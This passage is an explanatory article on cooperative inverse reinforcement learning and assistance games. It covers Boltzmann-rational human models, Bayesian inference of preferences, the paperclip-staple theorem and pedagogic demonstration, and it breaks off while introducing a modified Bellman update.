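# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and why adapting to a person in one task is not learning what people want in general

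## What does it mean to infer what a person wants from what they do?

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working towards what the person wants, when only the person knows what that is. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) as a formal statement of the problem of giving machines the right objectives. It builds on earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the problem of inferring a person's aims from a record of their behaviour.

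Suppose a household assistant spends a month watching a woman make her morning coffee. It learns that she grinds the beans fine, warms the cup, and adds one sugar but never milk. By the second week, it warms the cup before she comes down. If she then asks it to look after her savings, it will have plenty of evidence about how she likes her coffee, but very little about whether she would accept a year of losses for better returns over a decade, or whether she minds owning shares in a tobacco company. She buys cheap beans, which might mean that she is careful with money, but she might also like those beans, or the shop that sells them might be on her way home.

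People routinely infer what others want from what they do. Someone who sees a colleague pat his pockets at the door concludes that he is looking for his keys. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, modelled this skill as planning in reverse. In their model, the observer assumes that the other person chooses sensible means to some end, and infers which end would make the actions sensible. One action can be enough to shift the observer's estimate, according to the account of this work in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*.

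### Rewards, policies and tasks

To have a machine infer what a person wants, researchers usually describe the person's situation as a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes its parts. The process has a set of states, which are the ways the world can be (the kettle is empty, full and cold, or has boiled), and a set of actions. Transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) give the chance of each next state s′ after action a in state s. A reward function R gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is for the person. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less than earlier ones.

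A policy is a rule that says which action an agent takes in each state. Its value is the discounted total of reward that the agent can expect by following it, E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …], where Rₜ is the reward at step t. Q(s, a) is the discounted total that the agent can expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Filling a kettle gives little pleasure, so its immediate reward is about zero, but its Q is high for someone who wants tea, because they can then make it. Inferring what people want mostly means using Q, since most of what people do is a means to something else. A task is an environment together with a goal, so making coffee at home and making coffee in a hotel room are two tasks with the same goal.

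Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy. In chess, the reward can simply be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast chess with cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, which have no obvious reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first IRL algorithms in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and immediately ran into the problem that many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

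One reason to infer a person's reward rather than copy their behaviour is that the reward can still apply when circumstances change. An assistant that has only learned to open the left-hand cupboard and take down the tin fails on the day someone moves the tin. If it has learned that the person wants hot coffee by seven, it can work out a new way to make it. Arora and Doshi give this as a main attraction of IRL. Economists infer preferences for much the same reason. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied little over the years, so past data offer little basis for predicting the effect of a cut. Rawat and Rust describe how a team of economists inferred what Danish car buyers wanted from their choices under the high tax, then used those preferences to simulate the market under taxes that nobody had tried.

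The method also works at scale. Researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic against distance, hills, safety and scenery. Rawat and Rust report that the resulting recommendations improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24%, and they know of no larger published application of the method.

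### The Boltzmann-rational human

Inferring what a person wants from their actions requires an assumption about how wants produce actions, called the human model. In the simplest human model, the person always takes the best available action, which leaves no room for mistakes. If a coffee drinker absent-mindedly fills the kettle for tea, an assistant that uses this model must permanently rule out the possibility that they want coffee.

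The usual remedy is the Boltzmann-rational human, who chooses better actions more often than worse ones but does not always choose the best:

P(a | θ) ∝ exp(β Q(a; θ))

The hidden reward parameters θ determine which reward function the human has, from a set Θ of possibilities chosen by the designer. The formula omits the state s because it describes a single choice. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing each value by the sum over all available actions gives probabilities that add up to 1. The number β sets how reliably the human picks the better action. At β = 0, every action is equally likely whatever the human wants, so behaviour carries no information about what they want. As β grows without limit, the human becomes perfectly rational.

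*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) traces the Boltzmann formula to Luce's work of 1959, and *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) counts it among the most common behavioural models in IRL. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a principled argument for it. If the human settles for options that fall short of the best by some amount ε on average, many patterns of choice are possible. Of these, the Boltzmann pattern has the highest entropy, which means roughly that it adds no further assumption about the human's habits.

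Economists have long used the same formula but interpret the randomness differently. In their models, as Rawat and Rust describe them, the person always chooses the best action, and the choice looks random only because the person knows something the observer does not. In much of IRL, the randomness represents error. The two interpretations involve slightly different versions of Q and suggest different behavior for an assistant. If the woman has filled the kettle on a coffee morning by mistake, a good assistant points it out, but if she filled it because she noticed that the beans have run out, it should leave her alone.

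The same human model underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model against a reward model fitted to human judgements. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard practice is to give β one fixed value for the overall noisiness of the feedback. This is convenient but probably too simple, because the Boltzmann human's mistakes depend only on how much reward each one loses, while real people also make systematic mistakes. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* gives an example of routes through a maze that no reward function would make optimal, but that make sense for someone who can look only a few squares ahead. If the human model cannot explain behaviour even when the reward is known, we cannot trust it to infer the reward from behaviour. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*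 (2022) makes the stronger claim that inferring the correct reward from behaviour alone becomes impossible.

### Tea or coffee

Several rewards usually fit what the human did, so it makes sense to keep them all and weight them by how probable they are. The assistant's belief is its probability distribution over θ, given what it has seen. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) put IRL in this form. The assistant starts with a prior belief, multiplies the probability of each θ by the probability that a human with that θ would have acted as this one did, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) P(θ).

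Take a kitchen with a kettle and a coffee machine. The designer has listed two candidate goals, tea and coffee, and the assistant starts with a probability of 0.5 on each. Using the appliance that matches the goal has value 2, using the other has value 0, and β = 1. The human fills the kettle. Then

P(kettle | tea) = e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39 ≈ 0.88

P(kettle | coffee) = e⁰ / (e² + e⁰) = 1 / 8.39 ≈ 0.12

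P(tea | kettle) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) ≈ 0.88

One glance at the kettle raises the probability that the person wants tea from 0.5 to about 0.88. A second glance raises it to 0.98, if the person's goal has not changed.

These figures depend on the designer's choice of β and the prior. If β is 0.5, which models a less reliable human, the first observation raises the probability that she wants tea to only 0.73. If β is 1 but the prior on coffee is 0.9, because she has drunk coffee on nine mornings out of ten, the same observation raises the probability of tea from 0.1 to 0.45, so coffee is still more likely.

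The list of goals matters more than either number. Suppose the human is filling the kettle to make coffee in a cafetière. Neither candidate goal describes this, so the assistant gives tea a probability of 0.88 after the first sighting and 0.98 after the second, and becomes more confident in the wrong answer with each further sighting. If the designer had listed "coffee made with the kettle" as a third goal, with the same values as tea and equal priors on all three, the first sighting would have left tea at 0.47, kettle coffee at 0.47 and machine coffee at 0.06. Bayes' rule divides probability only among the members of Θ. Mathematical guarantees in this area often assume that Θ contains the true goal. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), for instance, requires the initial set of candidates to contain the human's true reward parameters.

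The savings account raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. A belief about a person's preference between tea and coffee can become arbitrarily precise without including anything about their attitude to financial risk.

### What "what humans want" can mean

To add such an entry, the designer would have to decide what kind of want the assistant should learn. The phrase "what humans want" covers at least three kinds.

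The task goal is what a person wants done in the present task, such as making a cup of coffee. General preferences are what that person cares about in every task, such as safety, honesty or cost. Shared preferences are common to a population, so inferring them requires evidence from more than one of its members.

Amin and colleagues give the clearest formal version of the distinction between task goals and general preferences. In one of their examples, a person gets coffee, drives to work and deals with co-workers. Each task has its own goal, but the person cares about health, solvency, and moral and legal principles in all of them. Amin and colleagues write the reward in any one task as a sum, Y = θ⋆ + R. The task reward R changes from task to task, and the assistant knows it. The term θ⋆ represents the person's general preferences, which stay the same across tasks and which the assistant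 doesn't know. (Their θ⋆ is narrower than the θ above, which fixes the whole reward function.) In another example, an automated car that earns reward for parallel parking may park perfectly but box in the cars on either side, so it does well on R but poorly on θ⋆.

On this view, a person's general preferences influence even how they make coffee, so watching them do it can provide some evidence about those preferences. But it is hard to tell which parts of the behaviour those preferences explain.

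*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes several possible targets for alignment, including instructions, intentions, preferences and values, mostly for the case of one person with one machine. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also distinguishes preferring something as a good thing of its kind from preferring it all things considered. The woman may think the expensive beans make better coffee but still want the cheap ones, all things considered. An assistant that orders a kilo of the expensive beans because she praised them treats the first kind of preference as the second.

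Even infants distinguish one person's preferences from everyone's. In *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?* (Liu and Sun, 2018), 13-month-olds in Shanghai watched an actor repeatedly choose one of two objects and say that he or she liked it. The experimenters then changed the objects' colours but kept their shapes. The infants looked longer, a standard sign of surprise, when the same actor now preferred the object of the other shape. When the actor asked which object he or she liked, they looked towards the right one. They did not do so for a new actor. So they extended the preference to a similar object but not to another person. The extension was modest, since a new colour is a much smaller change than going from coffee to savings.

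What adults want from AI systems gives some idea of how much people's wants overlap. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 written answers from 75 countries to a question about how an AI language model should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of them, and most other values in fewer than a quarter. People who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views included. The low percentages probably overstate the disagreement, because the answers averaged 40 words and someone who didn't mention truthfulness may still want it. Features that some respondents requested and others rejected, such as human-like behaviour and guardrails on content, are better evidence of real conflict.

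An assistant can serve a person well in one task after learning only the goal of that task, or only how to adapt to what the person does. Its success therefore does not show that it has learned the person's general preferences, and is even weaker evidence that it has learned what people in general want. Different authors contributed parts of this argument, which draws on theorems about what can be inferred from behaviour, experiments that reuse learned rewards in new tasks, and a long-running dispute over whether a useful machine needs to learn human values at all.

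## How does cooperative inverse reinforcement learning work?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had two objections to using plain IRL to build helpful machines. The first is that a machine that adopts a person's reward function as its own will pursue the wrong goals. A household assistant should learn from a person's morning behaviour, which often shows that they want coffee, but it should not try to get coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell expanded on this example in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk research. A robot watches someone's morning routine, infers the reward behind it and maximises that reward for itself, so it washes its own face and tries to drink coffee. A useful robot would make the coffee while the person washes.

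The designer can easily fix this flaw by giving the assistant one permanent objective, to maximise the human's reward. Whatever the assistant learns from watching the human then only improves its estimate of that reward.

The second, less obvious flaw is that IRL assumes the person does the task efficiently, as if nobody were watching. An efficient performance is often a poor lesson. Someone who makes her coffee without a wasted movement doesn't show the assistant where she keeps the spare beans, or what to do if the pot has stood on the hotplate too long. If she knew the assistant was learning, she might open the cupboard and point. The assistant might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or make a few bad cups under her guidance. Standard IRL doesn't allow for any of this, because the machine only watches the person act.

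### Two players and one reward

CIRL makes the human and the assistant partners in a game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it by the tuple

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴬ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of states, T gives the transition probabilities and γ is the discount factor. These are the same as in an ordinary Markov decision process, except that the next state depends on two actions, one from the human's set Aᴴ and one from the assistant's set Aᴬ. Θ is the set of possible reward parameters. R(s, aᴴ, aᴬ; θ) is the reward for a state and a pair of actions when the parameters are θ. P₀ is a probability distribution over starting states and values of θ.

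The game begins with a random draw from P₀, which sets the starting state and θ. Only the human sees θ, but both players know P₀. At each step, both see the current state, choose their actions, and then see what the other did. Both receive the reward R, but only the human can see how large it is, since the assistant could otherwise infer θ from it. In some later versions, such as the one in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), the human moves first at each step and the assistant replies.

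The shared reward distinguishes this game from the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer has to design incentives for an employee with goals of her own. The assistant has no separate goals, so if it does something the human dislikes, the cause is something it doesn't know. The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to learn, because a better-informed assistant can get more reward for both. The designer doesn't need to add a bonus for teaching or learning.

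CIRL is now usually called an "assistance game". Hadfield-Menell told Filan that he regards CIRL as the simplest kind of assistance game, but several later papers treat the two names as equivalent.

### An earlier model with a fixed human

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) had already described much of this. *AssistanceZero* (2025), a paper on scaling up assistance games, credits both it and the 2016 paper with introducing the idea. The 2014 model is called a hidden-goal Markov decision process. At the start of each episode, the human picks a goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a computer folder to find. The human and the assistant then take turns, and the assistant sees everything except the goal.

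The problem's description includes the human's policy π(a | s, g), which gives the probability that a human with goal g takes action a in state s. This policy need not be a good one. After each human action, the assistant updates its belief about the goal by Bayes' rule, as in the tea-and-coffee example, but with π in place of the Boltzmann formula. Because π never changes, the human is part of the environment, and only the assistant has a decision to make. The assistant's problem is a POMDP, a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden from the decision-maker.

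Even so, Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete, even when the effect of every action is certain. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast general method for them. But the proof relies on unusual cases in which the human's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help.

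They also studied an easier version in which the assistant can only make suggestions, such as a shortcut to a folder. The human accepts a suggestion if it suits the goal and otherwise ignores it without penalty. A simple rule works well in this version. The assistant makes the suggestion most likely to suit the human's goal, given the goals that the human's behaviour has not yet ruled out. Every rejected suggestion at least halves the total probability of the goals that remain, so with 1,024 equally likely folders the assistant makes at most ten bad suggestions before it finds the right one.

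The next episode has a new goal. The assistant can carry over an estimate of how this user behaves and which folders she opens most often.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the hidden-goal model as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in which θ stands for a goal state. The important difference is that the hidden-goal model assumes the human follows a fixed policy. Such a human cannot decide to be more informative because an assistant is present, so the model leaves out the incentive to teach.

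### Replacing two players with one coordinator

Letting the human adapt makes the game much harder to solve. Her best action depends on what the assistant will conclude from it, and the assistant's conclusion depends on what it expects her to do. In general, when two cooperating players have private information, each must keep track of what the other might have seen and believe. The running time of general methods for such problems grows doubly exponentially with problem size.

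Assistance games avoid the worst of this because the only private information is θ, which the human learns once, at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could therefore use a method that Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis published in 2013. The method replaces the two players with one imaginary coordinator, which sees only what both players can see and gives each of them instructions. The coordinator does not know θ, so its instruction to the human has to be a rule that gives an action for each possible θ.

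*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the device with a kitchen. The human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. The sandwich takes two units of bread and one of meat, and the soup takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. At each step, each player prepares one unit of an ingredient, or nothing. The coordinator might tell the human to prepare bread if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup, and tell the assistant to prepare bread. The human can follow her rule because she knows which meal she wants.

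The coordinator is a single decision-maker that cannot see part of the state, so it faces a POMDP. The first theorem of the 2016 paper states that this POMDP has |S|·|Θ| hidden states and that the coordinator can earn as much reward as any pair of policies in the original game. If the counter can hold up to two units of each of three ingredients, it has 27 possible states, so with two recipes the POMDP has 54.

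The coordinator doesn't have to exist, because its instructions depend only on things both players have seen. Each player can work out the instructions separately and carry out their own part. A NIPS reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought the original proof of this was either wrong or unclear. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral dissertation, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), spells out the step.

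It follows that the assistant's belief about θ is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it summarizes everything from the past that is useful for future decisions. Suppose two different histories leave the same food on the counter and give the assistant the same probabilities for sandwich and soup. The coordinator then faces the same problem in both cases, so the same instructions are best. An optimal assistant therefore needs only the current state and its belief. The human needs both of these and θ, and she can calculate the assistant's belief because she has seen all of its evidence.

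However, the belief is only as good as the rule used to interpret the human's actions. Under the coordinator's rule, she prepares tomatoes when she wants soup, so tomatoes on the counter are evidence that she wants soup. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac emphasise that each update depends on the human's whole policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. The summary is also sufficient only for this game.

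The reduction shifts some of the difficulty to the coordinator's choice at each step, which combines one of |Aᴴ|^|Θ| rules for the human with one of |Aᴬ| actions for the assistant. In the kitchen, with two recipes and four actions per player, there are 4² × 4 = 64 combinations at each step. With ten recipes there would be more than four million.

In 2018, Malik and colleagues removed most of this computation. A human who knows θ and how the assistant will respond to each of her actions picks the best action. A planning algorithm can therefore calculate her choice for each θ instead of trying every rule. In the kitchen, this leaves four options to compare, however many recipes there are. The original reduction gives a policy that is optimal only for a perfectly rational human. Their method also works for a Boltzmann-rational one, if the planner knows how her choices depend on the value of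 each action. Larger games are still hard to solve. According to *AssistanceZero*, earlier work on assistance games had considered about ten or fewer possible values of θ, usually in small grid worlds.

### Acting alone after the lesson

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues split the game into two phases to compare their model with IRL. The human demonstrates in the learning phase, and the robot acts alone in the deployment phase. For example, a person might show a robot round a kitchen, then leave for work while the robot acts alone.

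Their second theorem is that in the deployment phase the assistant should maximise reward as though θ were equal to its mean under the assistant's belief. The assistant will receive no further evidence, so it has no reason to experiment or wait. It should choose the policy with the highest expected reward, which is the policy's reward averaged over the assistant's belief about θ. If the reward is linear in θ, meaning that it is a weighted sum with θ as the weights, this average equals the reward at the mean θ. For other reward functions, the assistant should maximise the average of the reward functions, which may differ from the reward function at the mean θ.

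An assistant that follows this rule ignores how unsure it is. If one assistant is certain that θ is 1/6 and another thinks θ could be anything from 0 to 1/3, both will act the same way, so the human can't tell from their behaviour which of them understood the lesson better.

### Paperclips and staples

The paper's main example is about office supplies. The human wants some mixture of paperclips and staples, and θ, between 0 and 1, says how much she values paperclips relative to staples. If the players make p paperclips and q staples, the reward is

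R = θp + (1 − θ)q

Every value of θ is equally likely at the start. In the learning phase, the human makes two staples (0,2), one paperclip and one staple (1,1), or two paperclips (2,0). The assistant sees her choice and then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. The mixed option therefore yields 100 items, while the others yield 90.

An expert demonstrator, in the paper's sense, maximises her immediate reward and ignores what the assistant might learn. Two paperclips are worth 2θ, two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), and one of each is worth 1. She therefore makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. At 0.5 all three choices are worth the same, and in the paper she makes one of each.

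An assistant that expects expert demonstrations concludes from seeing two staples that θ lies between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. At that mean, 90 staples are worth 90 × 0.75 = 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so it makes staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is exactly 0.5. Then 50 of each are worth 50 and 90 of either kind are worth only 45, so it makes 50 of each. This policy is the assistant's best response to an expert, meaning that it earns the most reward given the expert's fixed policy. It is the same as ordinary IRL followed by maximising the inferred reward.

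Suppose that the human's θ is 0.49, so that she likes staples very slightly more than paperclips. Her three options lead to these totals:

| Human makes | Assistant's mean θ | Assistant makes | Total reward at θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 0.25 | 90 staples | 1.02 + 45.9 = 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 0.5 | 50 of each | 1 + 50 = 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 0.75 | 90 paperclips | 0.98 + 44.1 = 45.08 |

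The expert chooses to make two staples, which gives her 0.02 more reward during the lesson than making one of each. But this misleads the assistant about the strength of her preference, which reduces her reward afterwards by 4.1. She does better to make one of each, even though the assistant then infers a slightly wrong θ.

The same reasoning gives her best choice for every θ. If she makes two staples, the pair ends up with 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ). If she makes one of each, they end up with 51 of each, worth 51. These values are equal when 92(1 − θ) = 51, so the lower threshold is θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the upper threshold is 51/92, or about 0.554. She should make one of each whenever θ lies between these thresholds, whereas an expert does so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

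This proves the paper's third theorem, that there are games in which expert demonstration is not the human's best response to an assistant that expects it. The assistant doesn't need to change its policy. If it knows about the new thresholds and sees two staples, its mean for θ falls to about 0.22, but it still makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it still makes 50 of each. Neither player can now gain by changing policy alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to depart from expert behaviour to teach the assistant.

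Teaching raises the total reward only slightly here, from 69 to about 69.3 averaged over all values of θ, because it changes what the human does for only about a ninth of those values. One of the conference reviewers asked whether the result depended on the human and the assistant having different abilities, and in this example it does. If the assistant could make only 45 of each, mixing would give no extra items. A human with θ = 0.49 would then earn a total of 46 by making one of each and 46.92 by making two staples, so she would have no reason to teach.

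### Teaching in a grid

In the paper's experiment, the human and the robot can make the same moves. The human steers the robot around a grid by remote control for half the available time, and then the robot starts from a random square and steers itself. The reward of a square depends on how close it is to certain fixed points, which are the features, and θ gives each feature a weight between −1 and 1. The robot knows where the points are but has to infer the weights, which it does with maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method that looks for weights under which the human's route would have been likely.

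Both of the humans in the experiment were computer programs. One gave expert demonstrations. The other gave instructive ones, choosing the route τ that maximises

φ(τ)ᵀθ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the total of each feature along the route, so the first term is the reward that the route earns. The totals that the assistant would expect from a human with weights θ are φ_θ. The second term penalises routes whose totals differ from these, because such routes would lead the assistant to infer the wrong weights. The number η sets how much reward the human gives up to teach the assistant. In the paper's illustration, the expert goes straight to the best square and stays there, so the assistant learns little beyond where that square is. The instructive demonstrator visits both areas of high reward.

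Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested both demonstrators on 500 randomly chosen values of θ, with 3 features and with 10. They measured regret, which is the reward that the assistant loses by acting on its inferred weights instead of the true ones. They also measured how far the inferred rewards were from the true ones. Hadfield-Menell gives the averages in his dissertation:

| Features | Demonstration | Regret | Distance from true rewards |
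|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Expert | 11.3 | 9.7 |
| 3 | Instructive | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | Expert | 16.1 | 15.3 |
| 10 | Instructive | 4.3 | 13.3 |

Teaching nearly eliminated regret with 3 features and cut it by about three quarters with 10. More surprisingly, the last column shows that with 10 features, instructive demonstrations made the assistant act much better but brought its inferred rewards only slightly closer to the true ones. Some of the remaining distance may be harmless, since doubling every reward, for example, leaves the best route unchanged. But the result is an early sign that an assistant can serve a human well in a task without recovering her reward function. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" also notes that its measures of success had little correlation with one another.

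There are reasons to be cautious about the size of these effects. The instructive demonstrator knew exactly how the assistant would interpret her route, which few real people could know about a machine. Each demonstrator also gave only one demonstration, and a conference reviewer wondered whether this explained the expert's poor results. It may explain part of them, because an expert who started from several squares might also have passed through the second area of high reward. Two other reviewers wanted evidence that the model was useful in realistic settings, which a grid with simulated humans couldn't provide.

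In a follow-up experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied β, the parameter in the Boltzmann formula that sets how rational the assistant assumes the human to be. Regret was lowest at intermediate values. An assistant that assumes the human acts at random learns nothing from a demonstration. If it assumes she acts perfectly, she has no way to show it which θ is hers when many values share the same best route. If the assistant allows for some mistakes, different values of θ give the routes different probabilities, and the assistant can use the demonstration to tell them apart. The best β for learning from a teacher may therefore differ from the β that most accurately describes how often she makes mistakes.

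### What the results assume

The theorems assume that the human and the assistant begin with the same prior over θ. The human knows her own θ, but she also needs to know the assistant's prior to predict what it will learn from her actions. Suppose the office-supplies assistant began almost certain that θ was close to 0.47. If the human made two staples, its estimate would barely change, and it would make 50 paperclips and 50 staples. A human with θ = 0.1 who assumed it started from a uniform prior would expect 90 staples, worth 81 to her, but would get a mixture worth 50. One reviewer found it strange that the human should need a distribution over a θ she already knows, and suggested treating the prior as the assistant's alone, but she would still have to know that prior to make this prediction.

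Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the choice of prior over rewards should depend on its purpose. A company with many users could fit the prior to data, while someone studying worst cases would want to include as broad a set of possible rewards as they could. He was more concerned about features missing from that set. His example was Facebook, which measures how much people engage with the site but not how much they regret it.

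Filan also asked whether CIRL was meant for learning a specific job, such as designing a computer processor, or for learning everything a person cares about. Hadfield-Menell answered that it could describe both, depending on the prior and on what the assistant can do. An assistant whose actions all concern processor design would, if it played optimally, learn what its user wants from a processor but not her other preferences, because it couldn't act on them. So an assistant can play an assistance game optimally without learning its user's general preferences.

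The theorems also require that θ stay fixed throughout the game and that the human know it from the start. Hadfield-Menell conceded in the same interview that these two conditions are hard to satisfy together. If θ stands for what would be good for someone overall, it might well stay fixed, but it is doubtful that she knows it, and its link to her behaviour may be very complicated. If θ stands for how she feels from day to day, she probably knows it, but it changes. The second reading suits a task goal such as tea or coffee, while general preferences fit the first better, and the assumption that she knows her own θ is weakest there. He and others later studied an assistance game in which the human has to discover her own preferences by trying things.

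The best pair of policies is the one the two players would choose if they could agree on a plan before the human saw θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that programming both players in this way is "clearly infeasible in reality". Without an agreement, the players can settle into a worse pair of policies that neither can improve alone. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation proves this with a game about lava. Half of the possible humans like lava and half dislike it equally, but the human gives her demonstration in a place where several routes are equally good whether or not she likes lava. Afterwards, the assistant must choose between a map with lava and a map without. If the human picked her route at random, the assistant learns nothing about whether she likes lava and has to guess. As long as the assistant ignores her choice of route, she has no reason to choose differently.

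The human and the assistant could do better with a code in which one route means she likes lava and another means she does not. The assistant would then always choose the right map. But the opposite code would work equally well, and if the human uses one code while the assistant uses the other, the assistant will choose the wrong map every time. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that such codes can carry almost unlimited information about what a person wants but are brittle, whereas demonstrating the task itself carries less information but does not fail so badly.

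Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) relaxed some of these assumptions in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. They studied players who repeat a one-step game many times without agreeing on policies beforehand. θ may change from round to round, but not in response to earlier play. They gave efficient learning rules under which the two players' average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless two classes of computational problems that most computer scientists think are different are the same.

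This version also requires the assistant to see the reward after each round, which it cannot do in the 2016 game, and the human to follow a learning rule of her own. She uses the values of θ so far to calculate a good policy for each player, follows her own, and changes it rarely enough for the assistant to catch up.

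## How should an assistant read actions that are meant to teach it?

The teacher in the 2016 grid experiment was a computer program, but real people also act differently when someone is learning from them. In *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), 60 people crossed a grid of coloured squares to reach a goal. They knew which colours were safe and which would lose them points. One group crossed only for points. The other group also knew that a partner would watch them and then try a different grid, and that they would earn the partner's points as a bonus. The first group took efficient routes. The second group wandered through several safe colours and went back over squares they had already crossed about 1.4 times on average, compared with 0.1 for the first group. Both groups won about the same number of points despite the detours.

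What an assistant learns from such a detour depends on its model of the human. A literal assistant assumes that the human acts as if she were alone, while a pragmatic one assumes that she chooses her actions partly to inform it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, illustrate this with a robot learning whether it may walk on the grass. It already knows that the pavement is allowed, and the two routes are otherwise equally good. If grass is allowed, someone acting alone is equally likely to take either route, while a teacher takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both take the pavement.

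Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.5 chance that grass is allowed, and then sees her take the pavement. A literal robot lowers this to 1/3, because someone acting alone might have taken the pavement even if grass were allowed. A pragmatic robot lowers it to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. The literal robot infers too little if she is teaching, and the pragmatic robot infers too much if she is not.

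Teaching can help even a literal learner. Ho and colleagues used a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that nobody is teaching, and found that it learned the values of the colours better from the routes of participants who were teaching. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, studied pairs of simulated robots that move blocks. Learning was faster than in a standard pair when the teacher avoided ambiguous demonstrations and the learner was trained to recognise goals from its own movements, especially when demonstrations were few.

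### Choosing and interpreting at once

Pragmatic interpretation is circular, because each player's best policy depends on the other's. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, look for a rule of choice and a rule of interpretation that fit each other. They call such a pair a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium. The human follows the Boltzmann formula with one change:

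P(aᴴ | b, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(b, aᴴ; θ))

Q now depends on the assistant's belief b. It is the reward that the pair can expect after the human's action aᴴ, including whatever help the assistant gives later. An action that achieves little by itself can therefore have a high Q if it corrects the assistant's belief. The assistant uses the same formula in Bayes' rule to get its new belief b′:

b′(θ) ∝ P(aᴴ | b, θ) b(θ)

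Later help depends on b′, so Q depends on b′, and b′ depends on Q through the first formula. In an equilibrium, both formulas hold at once.

Fisac and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen with four recipes. The table shows how often the pair cooked the right one.

| Human's β | Human acts as if alone, literal assistant | Human teaches, pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
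| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

In a smaller game, the human wants soup but the assistant expects her to make salad. At one point she waits instead of adding spinach. She takes the same actions with either assistant, but only the pragmatic one infers from the missing spinach that she wants soup.

As in the lava game, opposite codes can both be equilibria. A person can press a red button to ask for a red object or a blue one, as long as both players use the same code. Fisac and colleagues note that people tend to settle on the obvious code, and that their model does not yet explain why. Agreeing on a code in advance also helps players who learn by repetition. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues bound a pair's total shortfall from the 63% benchmark. Over T rounds, the bound grows roughly as T^¾ without a shared code and as √T with one. Ignoring constants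 and logarithms, after 10,000 rounds the bound is 1,000 without a shared code and 100 with one.

### The modified Bellman update

Finding an equilibrium takes a lot of computation. The shortcut that Malik and colleagues found in 2018, which calculates the human's choice for each θ instead of trying every possible rule, is a change to the Bellman update, the step that planning algorithms repeat as they work backwards from the end of a task. A plan σ for the assistant consists of an action aᴬ now and a further plan v(aᴴ) for each action the human might take. The algorithm calculates α_σ(s, θ), the reward that the pair can expect from state s under that plan if the human's parameters are θ:

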